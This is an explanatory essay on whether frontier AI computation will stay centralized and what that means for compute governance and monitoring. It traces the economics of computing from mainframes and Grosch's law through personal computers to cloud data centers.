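# Will Frontier AI Stay Centralized? Economic and Technical Forces over the Next Decade, and What They Mean for Oversight

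## What centralized and distributed mean for AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that write text and computer code, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, need a great deal of computation, both to make and to run. Most of this now happens in large data centers full of specialized chips, and a few companies own the biggest of them. Organizations once did their computing on shared central machines called mainframes. Personal computers then put much of the work on people's desks, and cloud services later moved a good part of it back into data centers. Commentators disagree about whether AI will move outward over the next ten years, as computing did with personal computers, and the disagreement is hard to follow because "centralized" has several meanings.

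Whether AI stays centralized matters to governments because several existing and proposed rules oversee AI through the hardware it needs. This approach is called compute governance ("compute" means computing capacity, or the amount of computation that a task takes). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or FLOP, to train it. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. As Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, these rules apply to the making of a model and don't cover its later use. They also rest on the assumption that only a few organizations can carry out such large computations, in buildings that are easy to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls that assumption "increasingly fragile".

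Monitoring how people use a model also depends on where the model runs. A company that runs a model on its own servers can examine incoming requests and close a customer's account. An inspector can visit a few dozen data centers, but nobody can inspect a hundred million laptops. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling the use of models, and found that fifteen use technology that at least one major provider already has in production. But the ratings cover only commercial providers, and Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in coverage.

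### Training, inference and weights

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training is the computation that sets them. The developer feeds the model an immense quantity of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's predictions are wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that more than 100 experts helped prepare, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Some developers own the chips and others rent them.

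Inference is the use of a finished model. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that the chips first process the whole request at once, then produce the answer one token at a time, reading weights from memory again for each new token. A data center can share each of those readings among hundreds of users, which gives it much of its cost advantage.

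Training is one enormous job that a developer does occasionally, while inference is a continuous stream of small jobs. The two can happen in different places or under different owners. The boundary has blurred somewhat because developers now also improve a model's answers by having it generate long intermediate reasoning before it replies, which moves some of the expense and capability from training to inference.

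A model's weights are data, and anyone who has them can copy them. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of its Kimi K3 model. The download is 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per weight (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The leading American companies therefore keep the weights of their strongest models on private servers, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains, and customers can use the models without having a copy.

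An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code. Publishing weights is also permanent. A website can take the file down, but Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall the copies already made.

### Four questions inside one word

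"Distributed" is as ambiguous as "centralized". The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* applies "distributed compute" to any set of processors, servers or data centers that work together. By that definition, a training run inside a single building is distributed, and so is every run that produces a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time). In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) object that policy discussions conflate one company training a model across several of its own data centers with many independent owners pooling their machines over the internet. They reserve "distributed" for the first and "decentralised" for the second. A plainer name for the first is "multi-site training".

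It helps to ask separately where the machines are, who owns them, who holds the model's weights, and who can monitor or stop its use. When a company runs a chatbot on its own servers, the answer to all four questions is that company, which is probably why one word has seemed enough. In other cases, the answers involve different parties.

Kimi K3 has public weights, but a business can use it without owning any chips. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) describes one route, in which Microsoft's cloud platform handles identity and billing while another company, Fireworks AI, supplies the software and capacity that run the model. The machines are as centralized as those of any closed service, even though anyone can have the weights. Willison reports that Moonshot's license requires companies that sell access to models and have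 more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. This gives Moonshot a legal claim on large hosts, but no technical means of switching them off.

Apple did the reverse in 2026, when it introduced a proprietary model with 20 billion parameters that runs on the customer's own device. The device keeps all the weights in flash storage and loads only the parts that a request needs into working memory. The user owns the device and can take it anywhere, but Apple designed the model and trained it in a data center.

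The same family includes a larger model for harder tasks, which runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Apple says its privacy system keeps users' data from everyone, including Apple. If the system works as Apple describes, Apple cannot watch what people do with the service, even though the computation is fully centralized. Apple could presumably still shut the service down, so a company can be able to stop a service without being able to watch how people use it.

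Open weights weaken both powers for the developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI, says that after release a developer can no longer monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. But it adds that the largest open models take substantial compute and expertise to serve, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Kryś and colleagues similarly conclude that running an open model at scale still takes specialized chips, typically in centralized clusters, and that access to those chips remains a point at which a government could intervene. How long that holds depends on how large the useful models are and how large a model an ordinary machine can run.

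### Five present arrangements

Three ways of running models and two ways of training them are in use today, and they answer the four questions differently.

| Arrangement | Where the machines stand | Who owns the machines | Who holds the weights | Who can watch or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Large data centers | The developer or a cloud company | The developer | The developer, unless it has built the service so that it cannot see requests |
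| Personal device | Homes, offices, pockets | The user | The user has a copy | The user; for a proprietary model, the vendor may keep some control through software updates |
| Many independent hosts | Data centers of many companies | The hosts, or the clouds they rent from | Anyone who downloads them | Each host, for its own customers only |
| One company training across sites | Several data centers | The company, or the clouds it rents from | The company, until it chooses to publish | The company, and any authority that can find the sites |
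| Many owners training together | Scattered locations, linked by the internet | Many independent owners | Often the participants, or the public | A coordinator, where there is one |

For the two training arrangements, the last column refers to the training run. Once the model is trained, one of the first three rows describes its use.

Multi-site training shows most clearly why geography alone is a poor guide to whether AI is centralized. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Companies usually do this because a single site may not be able to draw enough electricity. One company still controls the training, and Kryś and colleagues expect the technique to reinforce the dominance of the leading companies by letting them get around limits on electrical power.

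Pooled training over the internet also spreads ownership. Kryś and colleagues give the example of INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect trained with contributors on different continents. Their machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. A fully decentralized version would have no coordinator, and participants would check one another's work with cryptographic proofs. When Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, no project had achieved this, though some aimed to. An authority looking for someone to hold responsible in such a project would face a very different problem than it would with a company that has six data centers.

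### Two expectations about the next decade

In *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Ahn (2026) compares today's AI to the mainframe era of computing. Mainframes sat in specialized rooms, and people used them through terminals that depended entirely on the central machine. Better microprocessors, memory and software then gave individuals their own computing power, and new industries grew up around personal computers. Ahn sees early signs of a similar shift in AI. Phones and laptops increasingly include processors designed to run AI models, small models are becoming more capable, and software can improve their answers by looking up information stored on the device. The result would be "personal AI", which adapts to its owner and keeps the owner's data local. Ahn expects it to bring faster responses, better privacy and more variety. Variety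 matters because, if every investment firm relied on the same central model, one shared blind spot could affect the whole market at once.

Ahn's claim is narrower than the comparison suggests. In Ahn's account, everyday inference and the fine-tuning that fits a model to its user move onto personal devices, while training the most advanced models stays centralized. Laws that regulate training would still cover the same few developers, but service providers could no longer monitor whatever moved onto the device. The argument from variety also depends on owners adapting their models, because ten million phones running identical copies of one company's model would share its blind spots.

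Ahn's analogy also needs a mechanism, and Ahn does not say when the work will move or how much of it will. Other research fills part of this gap. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) attributes the earlier shift to energy efficiency, as computing per watt doubled every year and a half from 1946 to 2009. The paper examines whether local models could now take over a similar share of data center queries. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a theoretical model of diminishing returns, in which the lead of very large models over modest ones shrinks over time. If that is right, restricting the total compute of a few developers may not stop frontier capability from becoming widely available.

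The opposing view is that economies of scale will keep the work in data centers. Goedecke, in *No, local models will not win*, estimates that running a given model at home takes about thirty times the resources, because a home machine serves only one user and its chips are less efficient. Goedecke also argues that people choose the strongest model they can afford. A laptop may well run today's best model in a year or so, but by then its owner will be used to something better and will find the old one frustrating.

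Goedecke names three developments that would prove this wrong: governments might ban AI data centers, progress might stall for very large models but continue for small ones, or a small model might become good enough for nearly everything. Goedecke doubts the third, because models that can do frontier mathematics are still worse than a good programmer at reorganizing a large body of code. This third possibility seems the most important, since it depends on what people will want from AI as well as on what chips can do. A person who mostly wants letters drafted may soon stop caring about frontier models, while a company that hands whole projects to AI may always want them.

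The two views are closer than their titles suggest. Goedecke would not be surprised if, in five years, most AI use passed through a small model on a phone or laptop that handled the conversation and sent the harder reasoning to a data center. Ahn could then be right about where people use AI, and Goedecke about where most of the computation happens. Any forecast that AI will move to devices therefore needs to specify whether it refers to requests, tokens, computation or money.

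"Local" also needs a definition. In *Will inference move to the edge?*, an episode of a Latitude Media energy podcast, the host, Shayle Kann, said that effectively 100% of AI computation now happens in large data centers. The guest, Ben Lee, thought that as much as 80% could eventually happen locally. He expected most of that to run at "edge" sites, which are smaller facilities close to users, and only about 1% on consumer electronics. Edge sites have operators and electricity bills, so a regulator could find them, though there would be far more of them than large data centers.

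## From mainframes to personal computers, 1950s to 1990s

The relevance of Ahn's comparison to AI depends on why computing first moved away from central machines. The move took about three decades. Cheaper hardware made it possible, but price cannot be the whole explanation, because many organizations bought small computers when large ones still did far more work per dollar.

### Why computing began in one room

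A mainframe needed its own room and staff. *An Analysis of Computer Decentralization* (d'Oliveira, 1977), an MIT thesis built on about forty case studies, describes how companies came to share one in stages. The accounting department usually bought the first computer, because bookkeeping was well suited to it. Other departments then wanted time on the machine and quarrelled over priority, so most companies handed it to a separate data processing department. Letting every department own a computer seemed out of the question because hardware cost too much, few people knew how to program or run it, and senior managers liked the idea of centralizing records that individuals and separate offices had kept.

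The first two of those obstacles faded over time. But by the late 1960s managers also believed that a large computer did more work per dollar than a small one, and that argument would still hold if the prices of both fell at the same rate.

### Grosch's law

Herb Grosch, an early computing specialist, published a formula for this belief in 1953. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) reprints the passage. Grosch wrote that a multiplication on a desk calculator cost about four cents, while a big computer did a million an hour for $400, or twenty-five for a cent. His general rule was that doing a calculation ten times as cheaply means doing it a hundred times as fast. If a machine has price C and speed S, each calculation costs C/S. Under Grosch's rule, that cost falls as 1/√S, so the machine's price rises as √S. Performance therefore rises as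 the square of price, which is the usual form of Grosch's law.

Suppose a $1 million machine does one unit of work an hour and a $2 million machine does four. A company that spends $2 million on two of the smaller machines gets only two units an hour. If it spreads the same money equally over ten machines, each does a twenty-fifth of a unit, and all ten together do a tenth of the large machine's work. In general, dividing a budget equally among n machines provides 1/n of the computing that one large machine would. A manager who believed this would be reluctant to let departments buy their own computers.

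Grosch had little evidence for his law at first. In *Grosch's Law Revisited*, a Computerwoche column from the minicomputer years, he recalled plotting the line on scrap paper in 1949 or 1950. The points included logarithm tables, desk calculators and a handful of early computers whose costs he could only guess.

### Testing the law

Kenneth Knight ran the first large test of Grosch's law in the 1960s. He gathered data on 225 computers introduced between 1944 and 1963, and estimated how many operations each performed per second on a typical mix of work and how many seconds of machine time a dollar of rent would buy. He then fitted a line with the same slope for every year, letting its level shift as technology improved. Performance rose as price to the power 1.92 for scientific work and 2.18 for commercial work, close to Grosch's exponent of 2. For mid-1960s machines, Knight found even larger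 advantages of size, with exponents of 2.5 and 3.1.

These exponents are uncertain. The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) refitted Knight's published data and got 2.38 for commercial work but 3.56 for scientific work. The scientific result is so far from Knight's that, unless Knight worked from different figures, one of the two calculations contains a serious mistake. Knight had dropped machines that fell well short of the line for their year, which may explain some of the difference. The Shape of Code also reports that fits to single years do not come close to Grosch's law either. All these analyses found that bigger machines gave more performance for the money, but they differ on how much more.

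Knight also suspected that the law described manufacturers' prices better than their costs. Manufacturers knew the law and could set rents to match it, and Grosch later conceded that its use in pricing had made it partly self-fulfilling. The distinction would not matter to a customer choosing between two computers, but a pattern that comes from one industry's pricing can vanish when a new competitor prices differently.

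Large machines were economical only up to a point somewhat below the frontier. Knight noted that the most powerful computers of their day, including IBM's Stretch of 1961, gave worse value than the law predicted. By his figures, a dollar bought about 770,000 scientific operations on Stretch and about 950,000 on IBM's slower 7090, which had come out eighteen months earlier.

By the 1980s the market also included minicomputers and microcomputers, and researchers who tested Grosch's law on it got results that seemed to conflict. Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, sorted computers into groups by size and power and found that the law seemed to hold within each group but not between groups. A reply, *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"* (1986), found different slopes for different classes and concluded that the law no longer applied to minicomputers. Mendelson (1987), in *Economies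 of scale in computing*, found no economies of scale, so twice the money bought about twice the computing. An economist objected in a letter to *ACM Forum* (1988) that Mendelson had assumed constant returns from the start, so his result only repeated the assumption. That is a fair objection to one study, but *Computer hardware performance* (1989) used two methods and also found no economies of scale among mainframes and large minicomputers from 1981 to 1985.

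A hypothetical example shows how Ein-Dor and Mendelson can both be right. Suppose a mainframe priced at 100 does 10,000 units of work. Under Grosch's law, which says that computing power rises with the square of price, a mainframe priced at 1 would do 1 unit. Suppose a new technology then produces a small computer that is also priced at 1 but does 100 units, and another priced at 2 that does 400. Grosch's law holds within each class, but a hundred of the cheaper small computers cost as much as the large mainframe and do the same amount of work. A line drawn from the cheapest small computer to the large mainframe therefore shows constant returns to scale, because the small computer belongs to a more efficient class.

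The microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip, created such a class. A mainframe maker built its processors from many parts and sold them in the hundreds or thousands. A chip factory could print the same small design by the million and spread the design cost over every copy. Economies of scale now came more from the number of identical computers than from the size of each. Computer ownership could therefore become widespread while chip manufacturing stayed concentrated. Today's large systems consist of many microprocessors, and The Shape of Code attributes their economies of scale to bulk buying and shared fixed costs.

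### Time-sharing and the computing utility

A large computer is only economical if it stays busy, and one person typing at a terminal leaves it idle nearly all the time. Time-sharing solved this by switching the computer among many people's programs so quickly that each person seemed to have it to themselves. At MIT's Project MAC, thirty people could use one large computer at once, according to Scientific American's *Information* (1966). Companies such as General Electric and Tymshare soon sold time-sharing over telephone lines.

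Computing looked a lot like electricity if it was cheapest in bulk and wires could deliver it anywhere, a comparison Greenberger (1964) developed in detail in *The Computers of Tomorrow*. He expected very large "information utilities", either as a regulated monopoly or as an industry that one or two giant firms would probably dominate, because the equipment and software both needed so much capital. Customers would shop from catalogues at home, pay with cards that a central machine checked, and trade shares without a broker. Greenberger thought such a service might be as common by 2000 as the telephone was in 1964. The management writer Peter Drucker went further in 1967, predicting that within twenty years a typical large company would be about as likely to own a computer as to own a steam-generating plant (reprinted in Infostory, *Peter Drucker on Managing Moron Computers and the Information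 Utility (1967)*, 2016).

By 1987, when Drucker's twenty years ended, computers sat on desks throughout large companies and the time-sharing industry had come and gone. The historians Martin Campbell-Kelly and Daniel Garcia-Swartz date that industry from 1965 to 1985. Greenberger had foreseen some of the trouble. He wrote that an electric company can supply a customer with one watt-hour almost as easily as a thousand, but a shared computer uses much of its capacity to supervise programs and move them around in memory, which could raise the real cost to several times the apparent one. Long jobs were also delayed when demand was heavy. He thought a new generation of machines might make the overhead insignificant. D'Oliveira cites an estimate that sharing would absorb about 65% of the hardware cost of one major system then under development. A dedicated machine without that overhead would start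 with nearly a threefold advantage per dollar of hardware, which could offset much of the advantage that Grosch's law gave larger machines.

Greenberger also pointed out that electricity flows without guidance from the customer, whereas computing is a dialogue that the user steers. He treated this as a qualification to the analogy, but it was probably the most important point in the article, because a person in a dialogue notices every delay. Many of the services he described had arrived by 2000, but most people reached them from their own computers.

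### Departments buy their own

Minicomputers were the first machines to move computing out of the central computer room. They fitted in a cabinet, and a single department could afford one. Digital Equipment Corporation brought out the best known, the PDP-8, in 1965. By Knight's figures for scientific work, a dollar bought 231 seconds on a PDP-8, enough for about 400,000 operations, or 8 seconds on Control Data's 6600, the fastest computer of the time, enough for 58 million. An operation therefore cost more than a hundred times as much on the PDP-8, although Knight's formula marks down small memories heavily and may exaggerate the gap. Digital still sold tens of thousands of PDP-8s in successive versions. A PDP-8 cost about $18,000 and a 6600 cost millions, and most buyers did not need that much computing power.

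d'Oliveira's case studies suggest what buyers did want. The actuaries of one insurance company ran a test job that took 45 minutes on the company's mainframe, presumably because it was working for others as well, and 17 minutes on a minicomputer. They also changed what they attempted. On a time-sharing service they had turned down jobs that would use too much time, and on their own machine they were happy to let a job run for four or five hours. The controller's division of a bank in Atlanta bought a minicomputer because the central department did not share its view of what was urgent. Another bank had found that programs for the central computer typically took two or three years to develop and were out of date when they arrived; it expected six to nine months on separate small machines.

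Most of these stories came from trade magazines and some from a computer maker's marketing department, and d'Oliveira warned that managers might have tidied up the facts. Most of the cases are also organizations that decentralized, so they cannot show how common decentralizing was. Deere, the farm machinery company, has a better count, because its central computer department surveyed the company each year for small computers that people were using independently. It found 35 in 1975, 102 in 1976 and 150 in 1977. Some of the programs on them had waited months in the central department's queue, then taken days to set up on the small computers. Elsewhere, a user whose department had bought its own computer without the central data processing department's approval refused to give a name or an employer.

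Grosch argued in Computerwoche that his law still applied to minicomputers once buyers counted the cost of the complete system. A bare $5,000 processor would run out of numbers to work on in less than a second. To do useful work it needed disks, more memory, printers and software, which made it far more expensive. He was right to warn against comparing processor prices alone, but he assumed that the owner of a small computer wanted it to do the work of a large one.

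### The microprocessor, VisiCalc and the local network

Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, after designing it for a calculator. *Bell's Law of Computer Classes* (2007) describes how the microprocessor's much lower cost led to a new class of computer, which then expanded to include more powerful and more expensive models. Hobbyists bought the first microcomputers in the mid-1970s, and the Apple II of 1977 came ready to use. It was far less powerful than any mainframe, and few offices had an obvious reason to want one.

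VisiCalc gave businesses a reason to buy personal computers. Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released it for the Apple II in 1979 as the first spreadsheet for a personal computer. A user could lay out a budget in rows and columns, change one figure, and see the program recalculate everything that depended on it. Time-sharing companies already sold financial planning software, but they charged for its use, while a manager with VisiCalc could try thirty versions of a budget at no extra charge. IBM entered the market in 1981 with a personal computer made largely from other companies' parts. Rivals could therefore copy it, and competition among them pushed prices down.

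d'Oliveira had warned that if each department chose its own computers, the organization might later be unable to share data or programs. Local networks solved much of this problem in the 1980s. Ethernet, which Xerox developed in the 1970s, linked the computers in a building so that they could share printers and files. By the early 1990s, many companies used personal computers for the display and much of the calculation, and kept shared records on a local server.

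### Weighing the explanations

Cheaper hardware explains the timing of decentralization better than anything else. Knight found that the performance a given sum could buy grew by more than 80% a year from 1950 to 1962, and faster still in the mid-1960s. But mainframes shared in those gains, so decentralization depended on the absolute price of the smallest useful system. Once a department head could approve that price, and later a household could afford it, the people who ran the central machine no longer controlled the decision to buy a computer.

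The wish for control explains why departments moved away from the shared machine. King, in *Centralized vs. decentralized computing* (1984), found that the traditional debate treated the choice as a trade-off between efficiency and effectiveness. He thought that organizational politics drove it, above all the question of who controlled the computing. d'Oliveira's cases fit this well. But the wish for control cannot by itself explain why so many departments left in the 1970s, because they had quarrelled over the shared machine almost from the start. They also had to be able to afford to leave, and by the 1970s they could.

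New uses explain why the market became so large. Many early buyers of personal computers had never had access to a mainframe, so they were not moving work off one. In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (1999), Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein explain why such buyers mattered to competition. Customers invest in programs and skills that work with one platform, meaning a family of compatible hardware and software, so a rival that attacks an established platform directly usually fails. Makers of minicomputers and personal computers instead began with customers whom IBM's mainframes served badly or not at all. They built up software and skilled users there, and networks of small machines did not compete seriously for the mainframe's own work until around 1990. This account is compatible with the other two and adds a reason why IBM's dominance in mainframes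 did not protect it.

*Intelligence per Watt* emphasizes energy. If computing per watt doubles every year and a half, it improves about a hundredfold in a decade. ENIAC, the 1946 American computer, drew roughly 150 kilowatts; after thirty years at that pace, the same rate of calculation would need a fraction of a watt. The paper argues that personal computers took over work once they could meet users' needs within a personal device's power limits, and that they never had to outperform mainframes. The history strongly supports the second claim, since the PDP-8 and the Apple II both sold well while remaining far weaker than mainframes. The first claim fits laptops and phones better than it fits early desktop computers, which plugged into a wall socket and were limited much more by buyers' budgets than by electricity.

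### What stayed central, and what made the shift possible

Central machines kept the work that depended on shared records, such as bank accounts and airline reservations, and the calculations too large for smaller machines. d'Oliveira's cases already showed this division. A paper company's minicomputer collected transactions and sent them to the central computer in one daily batch. A railroad planned to put small computers in seven agencies, each with its own files, and keep the master file at headquarters.

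For the rest, several conditions held at once, and each gives a question to ask about AI:

1. The small machine did some job well enough that its owner stopped caring about the large one. For AI, this means measuring how often people stay with a local model when a stronger one is available, and whether they still do so after the strongest models improve.
2. A complete system cost no more than a person or a department could spend without asking permission. Grosch's warning applies here: the relevant price is that of a whole machine with enough memory to hold a useful model.
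3. Small computers had a technology that made them a more efficient class of their own. This may be the hardest condition to repeat, because a data center can buy advanced chips too. The test is the cost of running the same model in both places, and whether the gap is closing.
4. Users of the central service had to wait, ration their use or pay for every attempt. An AI service with short delays and a generous flat fee would give its customers less reason to leave.
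5. Much of the work needed nothing that only the center had. A spreadsheet needed its owner's figures; an AI task may need live information, other people's records or hours of computation.
6. Owners could get software from companies that did not run the central machines. The counterpart in AI is a steady supply of new open-weight models, which requires developers who will pay for training and then give the result away.

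## From personal computers to the cloud, 2000s to 2010s

Personal computers kept getting cheaper and faster after 1990, but from the mid-2000s much computing moved back to central machines. Companies rented servers they would once have bought, and people stored their mail, photos and documents on remote computers. In this arrangement, called cloud computing, a provider runs very large data centers and sells the use of them over the internet. It resembles the utility that Greenberger described in 1964.

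Falling chip prices helped personal computers and the cloud alike. In the 1970s the microprocessor had made small machines more efficient than mainframes, but thirty years later the central machines ran on microprocessors too. *A View of Cloud Computing* (Armbrust et al., 2010) traces the cloud to enormous data centers full of commodity computers, which use much the same parts as ordinary ones. The data centers' advantage came from factors other than the chips themselves.

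### What size bought

Armbrust and colleagues estimated that electricity, network capacity, hardware, software and operations cost one-fifth to one-seventh as much in a very large data center as in a medium-sized one. Harms and Yamartino (2010), in *The Economics of the Cloud*, give some of the reasons. American businesses paid about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour on average, but a company free to build anywhere could find power for as little as 2.2 cents. Bulk buyers got up to 30% off hardware. One administrator could manage about 140 servers in a traditional company and thousands in a cloud data center, where software did the repetitive work. These savings came from running a huge number of ordinary machines together, rather than from using the single big machine that Grosch's law had favored.

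Harms and Yamartino put all this into a cost model. In their model, a data center with 100,000 servers cost 80% less to own and run, for the same work, than one with 1,000. Once the model also included the benefits of sharing machines and software among customers, an organization with about 1,000 servers of its own would pay around ten times what the same service cost in a public cloud. But both worked for Microsoft, which promoted its own cloud products, Azure and Office 365, when it presented the paper (Microsoft, 2010). The price differences are plausible, but the tenfold figure is more doubtful, and some companies' later experience counts against it.

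### Pooled demand

Companies that owned servers left most of their capacity idle. Armbrust and colleagues cite estimates that average use in data centers was between 5% and 20% of capacity. Owners had to buy enough servers for their busiest hour, and for many services the peak was two to ten times the average. In the paper's example, a service needs 500 servers at noon, 100 at midnight and 300 on average. It uses 7,200 server-hours a day, but a company that owns the servers has to pay for 12,000. Renting by the hour is cheaper as long as a rented server-hour costs less than 1.7 times as much as an owned one.

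A provider can offer such a price only if it does not end up with the same idle machines. Suppose each customer's demand varies independently and follows a bell curve, with an average of 10 servers and a standard deviation of 5. To have enough capacity about 99.9% of the time, a customer alone needs roughly three standard deviations to spare, or 15 spare servers out of 25. When *n* customers share a pool, their average demand adds up to 10*n*, but the standard deviation of the total grows only as √*n*, because one customer's busy hour often coincides with another's quiet one. The pool needs 10*n* + 15√*n* servers, or 10 + 15/√*n* for each customer.

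| Customers in the pool | Servers per customer | Of which spare | Average use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 15 | 40% |
| 100 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 10.15 | 0.15 | 99% |

Harms and Yamartino got a similar result when they simulated random web traffic. A pool of 1,000 servers could run at about 90% of capacity and still provide the service promised to customers, if jobs could move instantly between machines and demand varied only at random.

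Nearly all of the gain in the table comes from the first hundred customers. Pooling is therefore a strong reason not to put a server in every office, but it gives little reason to prefer the largest data centers to large ones. A big company with many unrelated programs can pool them reasonably well on its own.

The calculation fails when everyone is busy at once. If the demands of any two customers have a correlation of 0.25, spare capacity per customer never falls below half of what a lone customer needs (the square root of 0.25), however many join. In the example that is 7.5 servers each. With perfect correlation, pooling saves nothing. Retailers all peak before Christmas and American tax firms before the middle of April, so a cloud that served only retailers would gain little from having many of them. Harms and Yamartino's remedy is to mix industries and time zones. This can even beat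 the formula, since one group's peak then falls in another's trough. They concede that no cloud can smooth out swings that affect the whole market, and suggest that providers charge more at busy times, as some electricity companies do. (Batching AI requests is a separate saving, and it works best when users are busy together.)

### Renting without asking permission

In the 1970s, departments bought minicomputers to escape the queue for the company mainframe. By the 2000s, getting a new server was slow again. Even large companies planned their purchases six to twelve months ahead, according to Harms and Yamartino, and each purchase needed approval. A cloud customer could start a server from a web page within minutes and stop paying when the work was done. Renting now let people bypass the computer department, as buying had for d'Oliveira's actuaries and bankers.

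Hourly rental also let users speed up large jobs at almost no extra cost. Armbrust and colleagues point out that renting 1,000 servers for one hour cost the same as renting one server for 1,000 hours. A job that divides into enough independent pieces can therefore finish in an hour instead of six weeks, faster than it could on any machine a person could sensibly own.

Their best example of a surge is Animoto, a start-up that made videos from customers' photos. When it launched on Facebook, demand doubled every twelve hours, and it went from 50 servers to 3,500 in three days. It could not have bought and installed that many in time. But customers who rented carelessly could waste money, much as owners did. Harms and Yamartino report that Animoto later found that often more than half of the capacity it was renting sat idle.

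### Several devices, one set of data

Households needed faster networks to benefit from any of this. Time-sharing customers had worked over telephone lines, which could carry little more than text. Broadband, and later mobile data, made connections to distant servers fast enough for most everyday tasks.

People also began to own more than one computer. Files that once sat on a single desktop machine now had to be accessible from a laptop, a phone and a computer at work, and the simplest place to keep them was a server that was always on. The same was true of documents that several people edited. Search engines, marketplaces and social networks depend on other people's data, which no phone could hold, however fast it became. Better phones probably increased centralization here, because they let people use these services more often.

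By the mid-2010s, computing was split between personal devices, which drew the screen, took photographs and ran games, and data centers, which held shared data and did the searching and large calculations. In *Cloud-Client Computing* (2015), Peter Levine, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, observed that phones had more processing power than the large computers of earlier decades but served mainly as an interface to the cloud. He thought this was a waste and expected it to change.

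### What companies took back

Some work did leave the cloud, though mostly for other data centers. Dropbox, a file storage and syncing service, originally relied heavily on Amazon's cloud. It began moving users' files to its own machines in 2015, and by March 2016 it served more than 90% of users' data from them, Fortune (2016) reported. According to GeekWire, the company cut its spending on outside data centers by $92.5 million between 2015 and 2016 and spent $53 million more on its own. Over two years it saved $74.6 million. Dropbox was big enough to design its own equipment, and demand for storage has fewer sudden peaks than demand for computation, so the company had less to gain from sharing capacity with other companies. Dropbox told investors that it leased the data centers that housed its new machines, so for users, their files were still stored as centrally as before.

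37signals, a much smaller company that makes the project management software Basecamp, made a similar choice and moved seven applications from Amazon to its own hardware. Hansson (2024), one of the company's owners, says in *Our cloud-exit savings will now top ten million over five years* that its yearly cloud bill fell from $3.2 million to $1.3 million. *Back from the cloud?* reprints his earlier complaint about an "almost absurd premium" for protection against surges in use. He also acknowledges that companies with "wild swings in load" might fare differently. The pooling calculation predicts this difference, because a customer with steady demand has little spare capacity to save but pays a price that covers other customers' swings.

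The savings at 37signals are hard to reconcile with a tenfold advantage for the public cloud. Harms and Yamartino, however, compared costs, not the prices customers pay. Either their estimate of the gap was too high, or providers kept much of the gap as profit, or both. 37signals was also already paying for the data center space and power that its new machines used, an advantage a newcomer would lack.

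Surveys can exaggerate the scale of such returns because they count a company even if it moved only one program. S&P Global gave that warning about its own survey, in which 48% of organizations had moved something off the big public clouds within a year, down from 68% in 2016. In a survey by the data company Cloudera, described by Virtualization Review (2026), 66% of respondents said their organizations had moved AI work out of public clouds in the previous twelve months. In another, paid for by Cloudian (2026), which sells storage for companies' own data centers, the figure was 75% for work of any kind over two years. The software company Flexera asked about volume instead, and respondents reported moving back more than a fifth of their cloud workloads. Their cloud budgets still grew, as CIO Dive noted.

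Capacity is a better measure of the balance. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026) estimates that the share of the world's data center capacity in companies' own data centers fell from 56% in 2018 to 32% at the end of 2025. By then, hyperscalers, which run very large data centers at global scale, had 48%. An analyst at Synergy explains in CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off* that the amount of capacity in companies' own buildings had stayed roughly constant, and that AI servers have recently begun to increase it. On balance, companies kept their server rooms but put most of their new work elsewhere.

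### Levine's forecast

In December 2016, when many large companies had barely started using the cloud, Levine told a data center conference that cloud computing would "go away" in the "not-too-distant future". Channel Futures' *Andreessen Horowitz Partner* (2016) reports that he expected demand for massive data centers to shrink and devices to do much more computing than the cloud. He expected computing to move to the "edge", meaning cars, drones, robots and other machines that people use or that sense the world directly. He said this would begin in a big way within five years, in Business Insider's *The next multi-billion dollar tech market was quietly born this year*. He was also looking for edge companies to invest in.

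Levine (2019), in *The End of Cloud Computing*, the published version of a 2017 talk, gives three reasons to expect computing to move from the cloud to devices. First, a self-driving car generated about 10 gigabytes of data per mile, too much to send to the cloud, and it could not wait for a distant server to recognize a stop sign. Second, mass production of phones had made processors and sensors extremely cheap. In his 2015 article, he had put the cost of a device's processor and memory at a thousandth of a server's, with no cooling to pay for. Third, computing had already moved from central mainframes to personal computers and back to the cloud, which suggested that it would next move outward again. He still expected the cloud to store the most important data, learn from it, and send what it had learned back to the devices.

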